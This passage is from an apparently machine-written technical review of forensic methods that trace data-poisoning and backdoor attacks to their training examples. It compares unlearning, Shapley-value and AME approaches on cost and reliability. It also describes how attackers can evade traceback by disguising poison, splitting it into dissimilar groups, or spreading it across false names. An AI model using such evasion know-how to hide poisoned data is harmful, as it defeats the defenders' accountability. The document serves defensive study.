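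That comparison is essential for unreliable attacks. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, Witches' Brew worked on only about 30% of the targeted photographs. Suppose an attack works in 60% of trainings. If the investigator removes a group of harmless examples and retrains once, there is a 40% chance that the attack fails and the group appears responsible. If the investigator retrains ten times, the chance that the attack fails every time is about one in 10,000. The random group should also contain the same mix of labels as the suspected one. Otherwise, if the suspected examples are mostly images from the attacker's chosen class, removing them could weaken the attack just by making that class rarer.

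Li and colleagues ran part of this test with the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10. They had flagged about 97 of the 500 poisoned images, along with about 2,800 clean ones. Retraining without everything they had flagged reduced the attack success rate to 0%, while retraining without the 403 poisoned images they had missed left it at 100%. They conclude that the images they found account for nearly all of the attack. The second result shows that those 97, together with clean data, were enough to cause it. The first is harder to interpret because losing so much clean data may have played a part. Removing the 97 alone, or 2,900 images at random, would have shown whether it did. Each attack targets a single photograph, and they averaged over three random seeds, so the percentages may rest on very few trials.

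Even a clear result applies only to the accused group as a whole. This list passed the test even though 97% of it was innocent, so the investigator has to repeat the test on smaller groups before blaming any one contributor.

The identified examples may be poisoned even if removing them doesn't stop the misbehaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed 89% of the unknown blended poison images and almost no clean ones, but the attack still worked most of the time because of the few poison images that remained. An investigator who suspects this can train one model on trusted data plus the identified examples, and another on trusted data plus an equal number of other examples. If the attack appears only in the first model, the identified examples are enough to cause it, even if other poison is still hidden in the training set.

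## What does each method cost, and can unlearning make Shapley values cheaper?

Selective unlearning traced attacks in minutes or hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Shapley-type methods needed from about a thousand to more than ten thousand training runs to estimate a score for every training example, although most of that work can be reused in later investigations. In one set of experiments, replacing each run with unlearning was 8 to 195 times faster, but the resulting scores agreed only weakly with exact Shapley values, and none of the data was poisoned.

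### Counting training runs

A full training run is a convenient unit of computation because it doesn't depend on the hardware. Exact Shapley values for 10 contributors require the utility of 1,024 coalitions, and all but the empty one need a trained model. The number of coalitions rises to just over a million for 20 contributors, and for 50,000 training examples it has 15,052 digits. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes the exact calculation as #P-hard in general, which places it among counting problems with no known fast method.

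Estimating Shapley values takes far fewer training runs than computing them exactly. According to Lin and colleagues, the best earlier estimator for $N$ examples needed a number of runs that grows like $N\log\log N$, if few examples matter and adding data never lowers the utility. Under the same conditions, their average marginal effect (AME) method, which trains models on random subsets, needs a number that grows like $k\log N$, where $k$ is the number of examples that matter. With $N = 50{,}000$, $k = 50$ and logarithms to base 2, the first expression is about 198,000 and the second about 780.

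Growth rates leave out a constant factor, and here it is large. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues trained

$$M = c\,k\log_2 N$$

models, with $c$ between 8 and 48. For 50 poisoned images among 50,000, they used $c = 16$ when training from scratch, which comes to $16 \times 50 \times 15.6$, or about 12,500 models. The table compares this with other ways of investigating a dataset of that size. Models trained on small coalitions finish sooner, so the counts somewhat overstate the work.

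| Method | Operations for 50,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out effects, without repeats | 50,001 training runs |
| One complete random order for Shapley values | 50,000 training runs |
| AME from scratch, 50 poisoned | About 12,500 training runs |
| AME by fine-tuning, 50 poisoned | About 18,700 short runs, equal to some 1,400 full ones |
| Exact Shapley values for 10 contributors | 1,023 training runs |
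| Selective unlearning, yellow-square attack | About 3 to 7 fine-tunings |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | No training, only sorting by similarity |

The number of models AME needs depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on the size of the dataset. With a million examples and 50 poisoned ones, the formula gives about 16,000 models, only 28% more than with 50,000 examples. But if the attacker poisons a tenth of the 50,000 images, as in Shan and colleagues' yellow-square attack, it gives about 1.2 million. The assumption that few examples matter no longer holds in that case, and the lasso doesn't reduce the number of models needed.

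Lin and colleagues knew $k$ because they had planted the poison themselves. A real investigator wouldn't know $k$ and would have to keep adding models until the list of suspects stopped changing.

*Local Shapley* (2026) reduces the number of models to train. If only some examples can affect a prediction, many coalitions differ only in examples that don't affect it, so they can share one trained model. If only ten of the 50,000 images could influence the attack event, 1,024 coalitions would be enough for exact values. To use this in a traceback, however, investigators must already know which images could have influenced the event, which is a large part of what they are trying to find out.

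### Reported hours

Shan and colleagues timed their clustering and unlearning method on a machine with one Nvidia Titan X GPU and 12 Intel Xeon processors. The GPU was already several years old when they published the results in 2022, so the same work would take less time today.

| Attack | Dataset | Training examples | Minutes per traceback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Faces | 762 | 2.1 |
| Yellow square | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 11.2 |
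| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 19.2 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 21.4 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 600,000 | 57.7 |
| Yellow square | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 142.5 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 194.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 202.0 |
| Optimised trigger | VGGFace | 2,622,000 | 208.9 |

On VGGFace, clustering took up 83% of the time. Spreading the job over five machines cut the total from 208.9 to 49.5 minutes.

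The other 17% is about 36 minutes, in which the method had to fine-tune the network at least once. A single pass through 2.6 million photographs in that time would require processing more than 1,200 a second, much faster than a Titan X can train a network of that size. Each unlearning step therefore probably used a sample of the data or adjusted only part of the network, so the fine-tunings in the earlier table don't convert directly into full training runs.

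By comparison, Shan and colleagues ran influence functions on ImageNet for 15 days on four GPUs without finishing, using about 600 times the GPU time of their own method on the yellow-square attack. Faster approximations and newer hardware have since reduced the time needed. Ding and Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Strategic Machine Unlearning in Backdoor Mitigation*, used approximate influence scores to choose which images a model should unlearn. One round took 24 to 46 seconds on A100 GPUs, depending on how much they used of a 50-class ImageNet subset of roughly 65,000 photographs. Their method repairs a model whose trigger the defender already knows, which is an easier problem than traceback. The game in the title is between a defender and an attacker and does not involve Shapley values.

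Lin and colleagues report that training one CIFAR-10 model from scratch took 108.5 seconds, while fine-tuning the attacked model on a subset took 7.9 seconds. Multiplying either time by the number of models gives the total time to produce them one after another.

| Poisoned images | Training method | Models | Total time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | From scratch | 12,500 | 16 days | 54.4% |
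| 50 | Fine-tuned | 18,700 | 41 hours | 87.1% |
| 20 | From scratch | 2,500 | 3 days | 58.8% |
| 20 | Fine-tuned | 15,000 | 33 hours | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning is nearly 14 times faster per model, but it needs more models because its results are noisier. Overall, it was therefore about nine times faster with 50 poisoned images and little more than twice as fast with 20. Since the runs are independent, an investigator with 100 GPUs could finish any of these jobs within four hours.

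### One-off costs and costs per investigation

AME seems to need less computation per attack when the same model is attacked repeatedly. Its random subsets don't depend on the attack event, so the owner can train all the models in advance and store them. After an attack, the investigator only has to evaluate each stored model on the event and run the regression.

On ImageNet, Lin and colleagues needed 22 minutes on one GPU to run 40 events through 739 stored models, or about 33 seconds per event. Less than half of that time was computation, and the rest was spent allocating memory and loading the models from disk, which better engineering could reduce. The regression takes additional time, proportional to the number of models.

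For a single investigation, selective unlearning needs far less computation than AME. Preparing fine-tuned AME on CIFAR-10 took 41 hours, enough time for selective unlearning to trace the yellow-square attack about 220 times, although the two teams used different hardware. The owner also has to retrain the AME models after each substantial change to the training data, even if no one ever attacks.

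Selective unlearning could also reuse some of its work. The gradients that Shan and colleagues cluster do not depend on the attack event, and neither does the first split or the result of unlearning either half, so an investigator could save all of these for the next event. The runtimes suggest that this would save considerable time. Tracing Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 took 10.7 rounds and tracing the yellow square took 3.2, but Bullseye Polytope took only 8 minutes longer. If the rounds are about equally long, each takes roughly a minute, and nearly 8 of the 11 minutes for the yellow square are spent on work done only once.

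### What the owner has to store

Selective unlearning works only if the investigator still has the complete training data and the original training procedure. If a contributor has deleted their examples, the investigator can't compute the gradients or keep the model accurate on the remaining data during fine-tuning.

After the preparation, AME needs only the stored models and a record of which examples each one saw. Lin and colleagues' 739 ImageNet models have about 25 million parameters each, so together they take up roughly 75 gigabytes. The owner has to keep the models themselves because nobody knows in advance which input an attacker will use.

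Gradients can take up much more space. The usual version of the ImageNet classifier that Shan and colleagues used has about 1.5 million weights in its final layer. Storing one gradient of that size for every photograph would take nearly 8 terabytes, and keeping only the entries for their random 1% of the weights would reduce this to about 80 gigabytes. In the formula given earlier, each gradient is the product of a list of 1,000 class probabilities (minus a constant) and a list of 1,536 features. Storing these two lists for every photograph would take only about 13 gigabytes and preserve the gradients in full.

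Methods that compare gradients at several stages of training need a checkpoint from each stage. In federated learning, the server also has to save every client's update, which is as large as the model. With 100 clients and a model of 10 million parameters, one saved round takes about 4 gigabytes, so 100 rounds take about 400 gigabytes.

### Replacing retraining with forgetting

Most of the computation for a Shapley value goes into training a new model for each coalition. *Losing is for Cherishing* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the full model forget everything outside a coalition $S$ to find out what a model trained only on $S$ would do. The paper calls the resulting score the Unlearning Shapley value.

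Let $D$ again be all the training data and $U(S)$ the utility of a model trained on $S$. Ma and colleagues define a second utility function, the drop in performance when the full model forgets a set $T$. If forgetting works perfectly, it is

$$\hat U(T) = U(D) - U(D\setminus T).$$

To express the Shapley value in terms of $\hat U$, take an order of the examples and let $S$ be those that come before $z_i$ and $T$ those that come after it. A model trained on $S$ has forgotten $T$ and $z_i$, while a model trained on $S\cup\{z_i\}$ has forgotten only $T$. The marginal contribution of $z_i$ is therefore

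$$\begin{aligned}
U(S\cup\{z_i\}) - U(S) &= \big[U(D)-\hat U(T)\big] - \big[U(D)-\hat U(T\cup\{z_i\})\big]\\
&= \hat U(T\cup\{z_i\}) - \hat U(T).
\end{aligned}$$

Reversing the order puts $T$ in front of $z_i$. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, and every order has a reverse, we can write

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\hat U(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{z_i\}) - \hat U(B_i^{\pi})\big],$$

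where $B_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of examples before $z_i$ in the order $\pi$. This is the ordinary formula with $\hat U$ in place of $U$. Game theorists call $\hat U$ the dual of $U$, and a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values.

The equation printed in the paper has its two terms swapped, which contradicts the paper's own definition of $\hat U$. Ma and colleagues introduce the error when they equate $U(S)$ with $\hat U(D\setminus S)$, leaving out the minus sign. Suppose a single poisoned example causes an attack, so that forgetting it lowers the probability of the attacker's output from 1 to 0. Its score should be 1, but the printed equation gives −1, so an investigator who used it would rank the poisoned example last.

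The paper's step-by-step algorithm has the same reversal. It also adds the example to the set before computing either term, so following it literally would always give zero. The experiments probably used correct code, because removing the groups with the highest scores lowered the retrained model's accuracy, as it should.

To make the model forget data, Ma and colleagues raise its loss on that data. One penalty keeps the parameters close to their original values, and another keeps the model's outputs on a test set close to the original ones. This method doesn't require the remaining training data. In a traceback, the investigator would have to exclude the attack event and similar inputs from the test set, because the second penalty would otherwise help preserve the attack.

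### When only one contributor's data are available

Ma and colleagues also describe a version for an investigator who has the model and one contributor's data, but nobody else's. It treats the situation as a game with two players, the contributor's data $t$ and the rest of the data $r$. There are only two orders, so the contributor's Shapley value is

$$\phi_t = \tfrac12\big[U(t)-U(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[U(D)-U(r)\big] = \tfrac12\big[\hat U(t)+\hat U(D)-\hat U(r)\big].$$

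The paper prints the last form with the correct sign. The investigator gets $U(r)$ by making the full model forget the contributor's data, $U(t)$ by training a new model on the contributor's data alone, and $U(\emptyset)$ from an untrained model. Together, these steps take less computation than one full training run.

The score averages two measurements, one of whether the attack needs the contributor's data and one of whether that data alone would be enough to cause it. Leave-one-out effects measure only the first. In the traffic-sign example, the full model gives the stickered stop sign a 0.95 probability of being a speed limit sign, and an untrained model gives it 0.33. The other probabilities in this table are hypothetical.

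| Contributor | Attacker's output after forgetting their data | Attacker's output from their data alone | Two-player score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only poisoner | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| One of two poisoners, each with enough poison | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Honest, with all kinds of signs | 0.95 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Honest, with only speed-limit signs | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The duplicate poisoner now gets a positive score of 0.31, which would stay the same even with 40 such poisoners, whereas each one's share in the full Shapley value would shrink. But the honest contributor with only speed-limit signs scores slightly higher, because a model trained on nothing else classifies every sign as a speed limit. An investigator should therefore look at the two halves of the score separately and check how the model trained on the contributor's data classifies ordinary stop signs. Scores for different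 contributors also come from different games, so they don't add up to the total effect of the attack.

### How much time forgetting saved, and how accurate it was

On RTX 5000 GPUs, Ma and colleagues compared the time to train a model with the time to unlearn a given amount of data. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing, and GPT2-XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

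| Data and model | Examples | Training | Unlearning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 60,000 | 20.0 s | 0.99 s | 20 times |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50,000 | 3.1 min | 23.3 s | 8 times |
| Text, GPT2-XL | 1,000,000 | 17.7 h | 5.4 min | 195 times |

The largest speed-up depends on processing very little of the data. GPT2-XL went through the million texts five times during training, and each pass took about three and a half hours. At that speed, 5.4 minutes covers only about 26,000 texts, which may be why the model forgot them incompletely. It scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 means complete forgetting and 1 means none, while both image models scored about 0.

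Unlearning makes each coalition faster to evaluate but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions. Ma and colleagues divided the images into 100 groups and used 10 random orders, which requires 1,000 rounds of unlearning. At the speed in the table, this would take about six and a half hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 52 hours for retraining.

Their strongest test of accuracy used the two-player version. They split each image dataset into ten equal parts and compared the parts' Unlearning Shapley values with values from retraining. A rank correlation of 1 means the two methods put the parts in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.28 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.14 on the text, which came from three collections.

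These correlations are very weak, although Ma and colleagues conclude that their method is reliable. With ten items, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.28 occurs by chance about 40% of the time. With three items, a single rank correlation can only be ±0.5 or ±1, so the figure for text must combine several comparisons or use a different division of the data. The scores were better at predicting how well a model would perform after retraining without each part. This correlation should be negative, and it was −0.65 on CIFAR-10 and −0.54 on text, but only −0.19 on Fashion-MNIST.

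Ma and colleagues identify two sources of error. The first is randomness in training, which also affects retraining. Averaging over repeated runs reduces it. The second is that approximate unlearning doesn't fully remove the chosen data and damages what the model learned from the rest. Repeating the calculation doesn't reduce this second error, because it tends to go in the same direction each time. It probably also grows within each random order, since unlearning has to remove more and more of the training data, and eventually all of it.

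Even small errors matter when many examples share the blame. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, prove a bound on the error that a similar shortcut causes in Shapley values. Such a bound is possible because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two utilities, so if every utility is within $C$ of the truth, each Shapley value is within $2C$. If 50 equally effective poisoned images each have a Shapley value of about 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the probability of the attacker's output could therefore hide the value of each image.

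Ma and colleagues did not test their method on poisoned data. Their closest experiment was a search for randomly mislabelled examples, with 20% of 1,000 individual examples or 10% of the 100 groups mislabelled. Unlearning Shapley was worse at finding them than Shapley values from retraining, although with groups it did better than the nearest-neighbour method. They suggest that forgetting a wrong label changes a trained model less than learning it does. Backdoors may behave differently, since a model's confidence in the attacker's output often depends on the poison, but that needs testing.

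The best evidence on poison comes from the fine-tuned version of AME, which is a form of approximate unlearning. It found more of the poison than training from scratch did, and took less time. Unlearning Shapley could use the same very small subsets as AME, because the equation for $\hat U$ works for random subsets as well as for random orders. Subsets that small leave little poison to maintain a backdoor.

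### Scoring contributors or clusters

An investigator can often save more time by scoring fewer items than by producing each model faster. With ten contributors, exact Shapley values on CIFAR-10 would take at most 53 hours of retraining at Ma and colleagues' speeds, or less than 7 hours of unlearning. With 20 contributors, this would take about six years of retraining or nine months of unlearning, so the investigator would need to sample coalitions instead.

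Grouping also reduces the number of models AME needs, mainly because it reduces the number of poisoned items. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, 100 poisoned photographs came from five of 5,025 web sources. Scoring the sources took 739 models. By the same formula, scoring all 1.2 million photographs individually would have taken about 24,000. When they searched groups of Amazon reviewers and then individuals, they used the same 1,500 or so models for both stages, so the second stage needed no further training.

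An investigator who doesn't know who supplied which example can use clusters of examples in place of contributors. The investigator could divide the data into ten clusters by their gradients, as Shan and colleagues do, and compute their exact Shapley values with 1,023 rounds of unlearning. This would measure how much each cluster contributed, which the yes-or-no test of innocence does not, and could reveal poison split between two clusters. The investigator would then divide the highest-scoring clusters further.

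*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) found that scoring groups takes less computation than scoring individual examples and is about as faithful to the model's real behaviour. The experiments used small and medium-sized datasets for tasks such as discarding unhelpful data or finding wrong labels. Those tasks tolerate coarse scores better than an investigation does. Everyone in a group shares its score, so if one poisoner is grouped with nine honest people, the investigator can only use the score to narrow the search to those ten.

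Researchers working on image generators have gone furthest in reducing the compute needed to calculate Shapley values for contributors, because each coalition takes so much compute to evaluate. Generating the 50,000 images that a standard quality measure requires can take about five GPU-days, not counting training. Lin, Lu and colleagues remove some of the generator's parameters and then briefly fine-tune the smaller model on each coalition's data, which speeds up both training and generation.

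*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) does no training for the coalitions. It represents each coalition by using the original generator to produce images only from the members' text prompts, such as the names of particular artists. It then fits a set of decision trees to predict the utility of any coalition, and computes exact Shapley values for the trees. This works if the model would respond to each prompt in much the same way without the other contributors' data.

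A backdoor breaks that assumption. If one contributor's poison changes how the model responds to everyone's prompts, leaving out that contributor's prompts doesn't remove the effect, because the generator still contains the poison. Lu and colleagues used their method to locate sources of misleading patterns in medical images, so it can find some kinds of harmful data. But for a backdoor, the investigator has to retrain the model without the contributor's data or make the model forget it.

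## When is a score strong enough to accuse someone?

A high score supports an accusation only if the investigator can rule out chance, ordinary error and manipulation. The investigator has good ways to check for chance, such as repeating the training or adding decoy variables to the calculation to see how high they score. Telling poisoning from an ordinary error is harder, especially with Shapley-type scores, which are also high for unpoisoned examples that helped cause a mistake. Most research on manipulation concerns people who want a higher score because it pays them more, whereas a poisoner wants a lower one.

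### The same calculation with another random seed

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 images five times by their contribution to accuracy on separate images, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values. Whatever cutoff they chose, up to half of the data, fewer than 10% of the top-ranked images stayed above it in all five runs. An investigator who blamed the top-scoring images would therefore have blamed a largely different set each time.

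A single image hardly changes a model's general accuracy, so noise can easily hide its effect. Scores for an attack event should be steadier, because the poison can move the probability of the attacker's output from near 0 to near 1. But if 50 images share that effect equally, each has a Shapley value of only 0.02. Suppose the estimate for one image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single run then can't reliably distinguish 0.02 from zero. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard error to 0.005, which puts a score of 0.02 four standard errors above zero.

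Influence scores also vary between random seeds. *f-INE* (2025) compares the sets of "most influential" examples across seeds and finds large differences. It proposes treating influence as a statistical test that compares the distribution of an example's scores over many training runs with the distribution after removing the example.

Averages can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) reports training examples that drastically change the spread of a model's possible outputs without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose every model trained without a certain batch gives the attacker's output with probability 0.5. When the batch is included, half of the training runs produce a model that always gives that output, and the other half produce a model that never does. The batch's average effect is zero, even though it made the attack certain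 in half of the models. An investigator should therefore keep the result of each training run as well as the average.

### Does the Banzhaf value solve the problem?

With 20 examples, the Shapley value gives each coalition size a weight of 1/20. Only one coalition has no members, so it gets the full 1/20, and one unlucky training run there has a large effect on the score. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to all 524,288 coalitions that an example could join, so no single run affects the score much. In the five-seed test, the Banzhaf rankings had an average correlation of 0.856.

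Wang and Jia explain this with a "safety margin". Suppose that at every coalition size, adding example $i$ raises the utility by at least $\tau$ more, on average, than adding example $j$. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could make the two scores tie or change places, where the total is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions. They prove that it is

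$$\tau \ \text{(leave-one-out)}, \qquad \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}} \ \text{(Shapley)}, \qquad \tau\, 2^{n/2-1} \ \text{(Banzhaf)},$$

and that no other semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. For 20 examples, the three margins are $\tau$, about $13\tau$ and $512\tau$. Spread over roughly a million coalitions, the last figure allows a typical error of $\tau/2$ in each utility, compared with about $0.013\tau$ for the Shapley value.

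These figures are for the worst case, in which errors fall exactly where they do the most harm, as random noise rarely does. The theorem also assumes that $i$ has a larger effect than $j$ at every coalition size. Redundant poison breaks this assumption. Once a coalition contains enough poison to cause the attack, adding another poisoned image changes the outcome no more than adding an innocent one, so $\tau$ is zero and the margin disappears.

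A stable ranking can still contain the same errors on every run. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of examples, so precision and recall were equal. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the examples flagged by Banzhaf values were mislabelled, compared with 15% for Shapley values and an expected 10% for random choice. Banzhaf values did best of the seven methods on six of the 13 datasets. On a fraud dataset, 65% of the examples flagged by Shapley values were mislabelled, compared with 47% for Banzhaf values.

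The Banzhaf value gives most of its weight to coalitions with about half the data, which can be a serious weakness when tracing backdoors. When Lin and colleagues used only subsets of about that size, they missed most of the poisoned sources in EMNIST.

### Noise in the input under investigation

The validation data used to measure utility are another source of error. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the validation inputs. They used nearest-neighbour Shapley values with five neighbours on artificial data and six real datasets. As the noise increased, the scores moved towards zero and fewer training examples had positive scores.

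This happens because a small change to an input can change which training examples are nearest to it. If the input's five nearest neighbours have mixed labels, noise makes positive and negative contributions cancel, and all the scores shrink. If the input lies well inside one class, the scores keep most of their spread, but the credit is less concentrated. In a test with two validation inputs, about 700 training examples lost their positive scores when both inputs lay inside a class, compared with about 500 or 300 when at least one lay near a boundary.

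A traceback usually has only one input, and the stickered stop sign probably lies near a boundary, with both poisoned images and clean images of stop signs among its neighbours. If the investigator has only a blurred copy of the photograph, every score could be close to zero even though the poison caused the attack. An investigator using a threshold chosen on sharp photographs might then clear everyone.

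Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the spread of the scores and the share that are positive. But both values come from a noise-free calculation, and an investigator who could run that calculation would not need the correction. It is better to preserve the exact input and compare each score with others from the same event.

### Decoys that measure chance

With 50,000 training examples, some innocent ones will score high by luck. Even if each innocent example has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 50 of them would be flagged. Lin and colleagues limit such errors with knockoffs, which are decoy variables that cannot have affected the result.

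They add the knockoffs to the regression that estimates average marginal effects (AME). To make a knockoff for an example, they draw a second random decision about including it, with the same inclusion rate $p$, and record that decision without acting on it. The regression then estimates a coefficient $\hat\beta_i$ for the real example and $\tilde\beta_i$ for its knockoff. Any apparent effect of the knockoff must be due to chance. They compare the two with

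$$W_i = \max(\hat\beta_i, 0) - \max(\tilde\beta_i, 0).$$

For an example with no effect, the real variable and the knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many large positive values are due to chance. Lin and colleagues flag every example with $W_i \geq t$, using the smallest threshold $t > 0$ for which

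$$\frac{\#\{i: W_i \leq -t\}}{\#\{i: W_i \geq t\}} \leq q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false discoveries they are willing to accept. Suppose $q$ is 10%, 40 examples lie above $t$ and 3 lie below $-t$. The ratio is 7.5%, so they would flag the 40 and expect about three of them to be there by luck. In their tests on images, they needed the knockoffs to keep precision consistently high.

The formal guarantee is weaker than a 10% limit on false accusations. If $R$ is the number of flagged examples and $F$ the number of those that had no effect, it is

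$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{R + 1/q}\right] \leq q.$$

With $q = 0.1$, a method that always flagged exactly one example, and was always wrong, would satisfy this guarantee, because $1/11$ is less than $0.1$. The guarantee is meaningful only for long lists of flagged examples. A stricter version adds one to the ratio's numerator and limits the expected share of false discoveries to $q$, but at 10% it must flag either no examples or at least ten. In the ImageNet experiment, where five web sources supplied the poison, it could not have flagged all five without also flagging at least five others. Lin and colleagues chose the weaker version because it works better when there are few culprits.

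Both versions control an average over many investigations, so any single list may be worse than that average. They also assume that an example with an average effect of zero doesn't affect the outcome, whatever other examples are in the subset. This assumption fails when an example helps the attack in some subsets and hinders it equally in others.

More importantly, knockoffs limit false accusations only among examples that had no effect on the attack. An unpoisoned image of a speed-limit sign can still be flagged if it makes the attack more likely.

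Knockoffs of this kind need a regression on random subsets, so they do not work with clustering or gradient comparisons. Rose and colleagues instead set their thresholds using the ordinary mistakes of models trained on clean data.

### Poisoning or an ordinary mistake?

Lin and colleagues also applied AME to an unpoisoned subset of ImageNet to find which training images led to particular predictions, some right and some wrong. The method picked out images that looked similar to the one being classified, and removing them lowered the model's confidence in its prediction more than removing random images did. AME thus finds causes of ordinary mistakes as well as of attacks, so an innocent contributor's photographs could get a high score and pass the knockoff test and even the retraining test described earlier.

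Exact Shapley values can't rule out poisoning either. They always add up to the total increase in the probability of the wrong output, so someone gets the highest score after every mistake, whether or not anyone poisoned the data.

Shan and colleagues rule out poisoning if the wrong answer weakens no matter which of the first two clusters the model unlearns. They then treat the event as an ordinary error or an evasion attack.

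This test could wrongly implicate clean data. Suppose the classifier mistakes an unaltered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Clean stop signs in the training data work against that error, so unlearning a cluster of them might make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The method would then rule out that cluster and treat the clean speed-limit signs as suspect.

Their experiments are reassuring, however, because the method never attributed an evasion attack or an ordinary error to poisoning. Perhaps training a model to give uncertain predictions on a large cluster lowers its confidence broadly enough to avoid the problem.

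A method that raises no false alarms in 500 ordinary errors could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. If a company investigated 1,000 errors and only one was due to poisoning, that rate would produce about six false alarms for the one real attack. The check that accompanies FLForensics, the method for federated learning, misjudged one of 50 ordinary errors, and a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms. An investigator therefore needs some independent reason to suspect an attack, such as the same sticker appearing in several reported errors.

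Even a correct finding that bad data caused the error doesn't establish intent. A tired labeller who marks a batch of stop signs as speed limit signs can cause the same error as an attacker, and the score would be the same in both cases.

### Attackers who know the method

Shan and colleagues also tested the traceback against attackers who try to evade it. They assumed the attacker could read all the training data, knew how the model would be trained and how the traceback worked, and could change each input value by up to 10%. They tried several evasions on seven of their nine combinations of attack and dataset.

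The table gives detailed results for three of the evasions, in which the attacker disguised the poison as innocent data, added harmless data to confuse the clustering, or divided the poison into two dissimilar groups. Each cell gives the percentage without the evasion, then with it. For the first two evasions, the second figure comes from the strongest version that left the attack working at all. For the third, it comes from the version that separated the two groups most.

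| Evasion | Attack | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Optimised trigger, VGGFace | 99.5 → 28.3 | 99.5 → 95.9 | 98.9 → 96.7 |
| Disguise | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1 → 8.7 | 98.4 → 95.9 | 96.8 → 95.1 |
| Harmless data | Optimised trigger, VGGFace | 99.8 → 21.0 | 99.8 → 94.1 | 99.9 → 98.7 |
| Harmless data | Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 86.1 → 13.1 | 98.4 → 94.3 | 96.8 → 96.6 |
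| Two groups | Optimised trigger, VGGFace | 99.8 → 97.1 | 99.8 → 97.3 | 99.9 → 96.9 |

The first two evasions ruined the attack long before they defeated the traceback. Dividing the poison had almost no drawback for the attacker but did little to hinder the traceback, because images with the same trigger and purpose stayed close together in gradient space. Shan and colleagues also combined two triggers in one input, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. A backdoor that works only on certain images, designed to make poison hard to distinguish from clean data inside the network, lowered both by less than 4%.

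Small losses of precision matter more on large datasets. Shan and colleagues say the largest loss from any evasion is under 4%, but precision falls by 5.7 points in the third row. If a tenth of the 2.6 million VGGFace photographs were poisoned, the number of wrongly flagged ones would rise from about 500 to about 16,000. Many of these might be harmless photographs that the attacker added, in which case the accusation would still be against the right person.

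The team that designed the method also designed the evasions, and outsiders often find weaknesses that designers miss. Rose and colleagues, who have a competing method, did more damage to a related unlearning test, partly by giving poisoned images random labels.

All of these attackers were trying to hide, and none tried to craft an event that would frame an innocent contributor. Shan and colleagues leave framing to future work. They expect it to be difficult, partly because the attacker would need access to the training data, but their own informed attacker already had that access.

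### One contributor, several names

Shapley values for contributors depend on who counts as a contributor. *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, by Lee, Liu and colleagues, describes a "shell company attack", in which a data supplier splits its data among several names to collect a larger total payment. They prove that splitting raises the expected total when the utility meets the condition

$$g(s) - g(s+1) > g(s+1) - g(s+2),$$

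where $g(s)$ is the average gain in utility from adding one more example to $s$ examples drawn from the same source. Accuracy often behaves this way, because each extra example helps less than the one before and the decline itself slows down.

They demonstrated the effect on an image generator trained on four companies' logos, with 30 images from each. When they split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, each company's combined share rose. Both then received more credit than Vodafone for pictures generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

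A poisoner would want the opposite result, and a backdoor can provide it because its effect may switch on abruptly instead of levelling off. Suppose an attack needs 150 stickered stop signs, town A supplies 100, and towns B and C unknowingly copy 50 each from the web. With the honest data always included, the attack needs A plus either B or C. A's Shapley value is 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. If A had split its photographs equally between two names, the attack would need any three of four equal contributors, and each would score 1/4. A's total would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, B and C would look more responsible, and neither of A's names would stand out.

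Lee and colleagues' remedy, described earlier, is to add up the individual scores of each contributor's examples. Each of the 200 photographs here scores 1/200, so A's total is 1/2 however many names it uses. The number of names A uses no longer affects B's and C's scores either. But the investigator can calculate A's total only if they know that both names belong to A. The remedy also doesn't address people copying other contributors' examples, which Lee and colleagues call an open problem.

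### Grouping the copies first

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proves that no payment rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and make splitting unprofitable. The proof is a small example in which A and B are both needed to produce a value of 1, so each gets 1/2. If A splits into two names and all three names are needed, each gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3.

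They therefore change what the score applies to:

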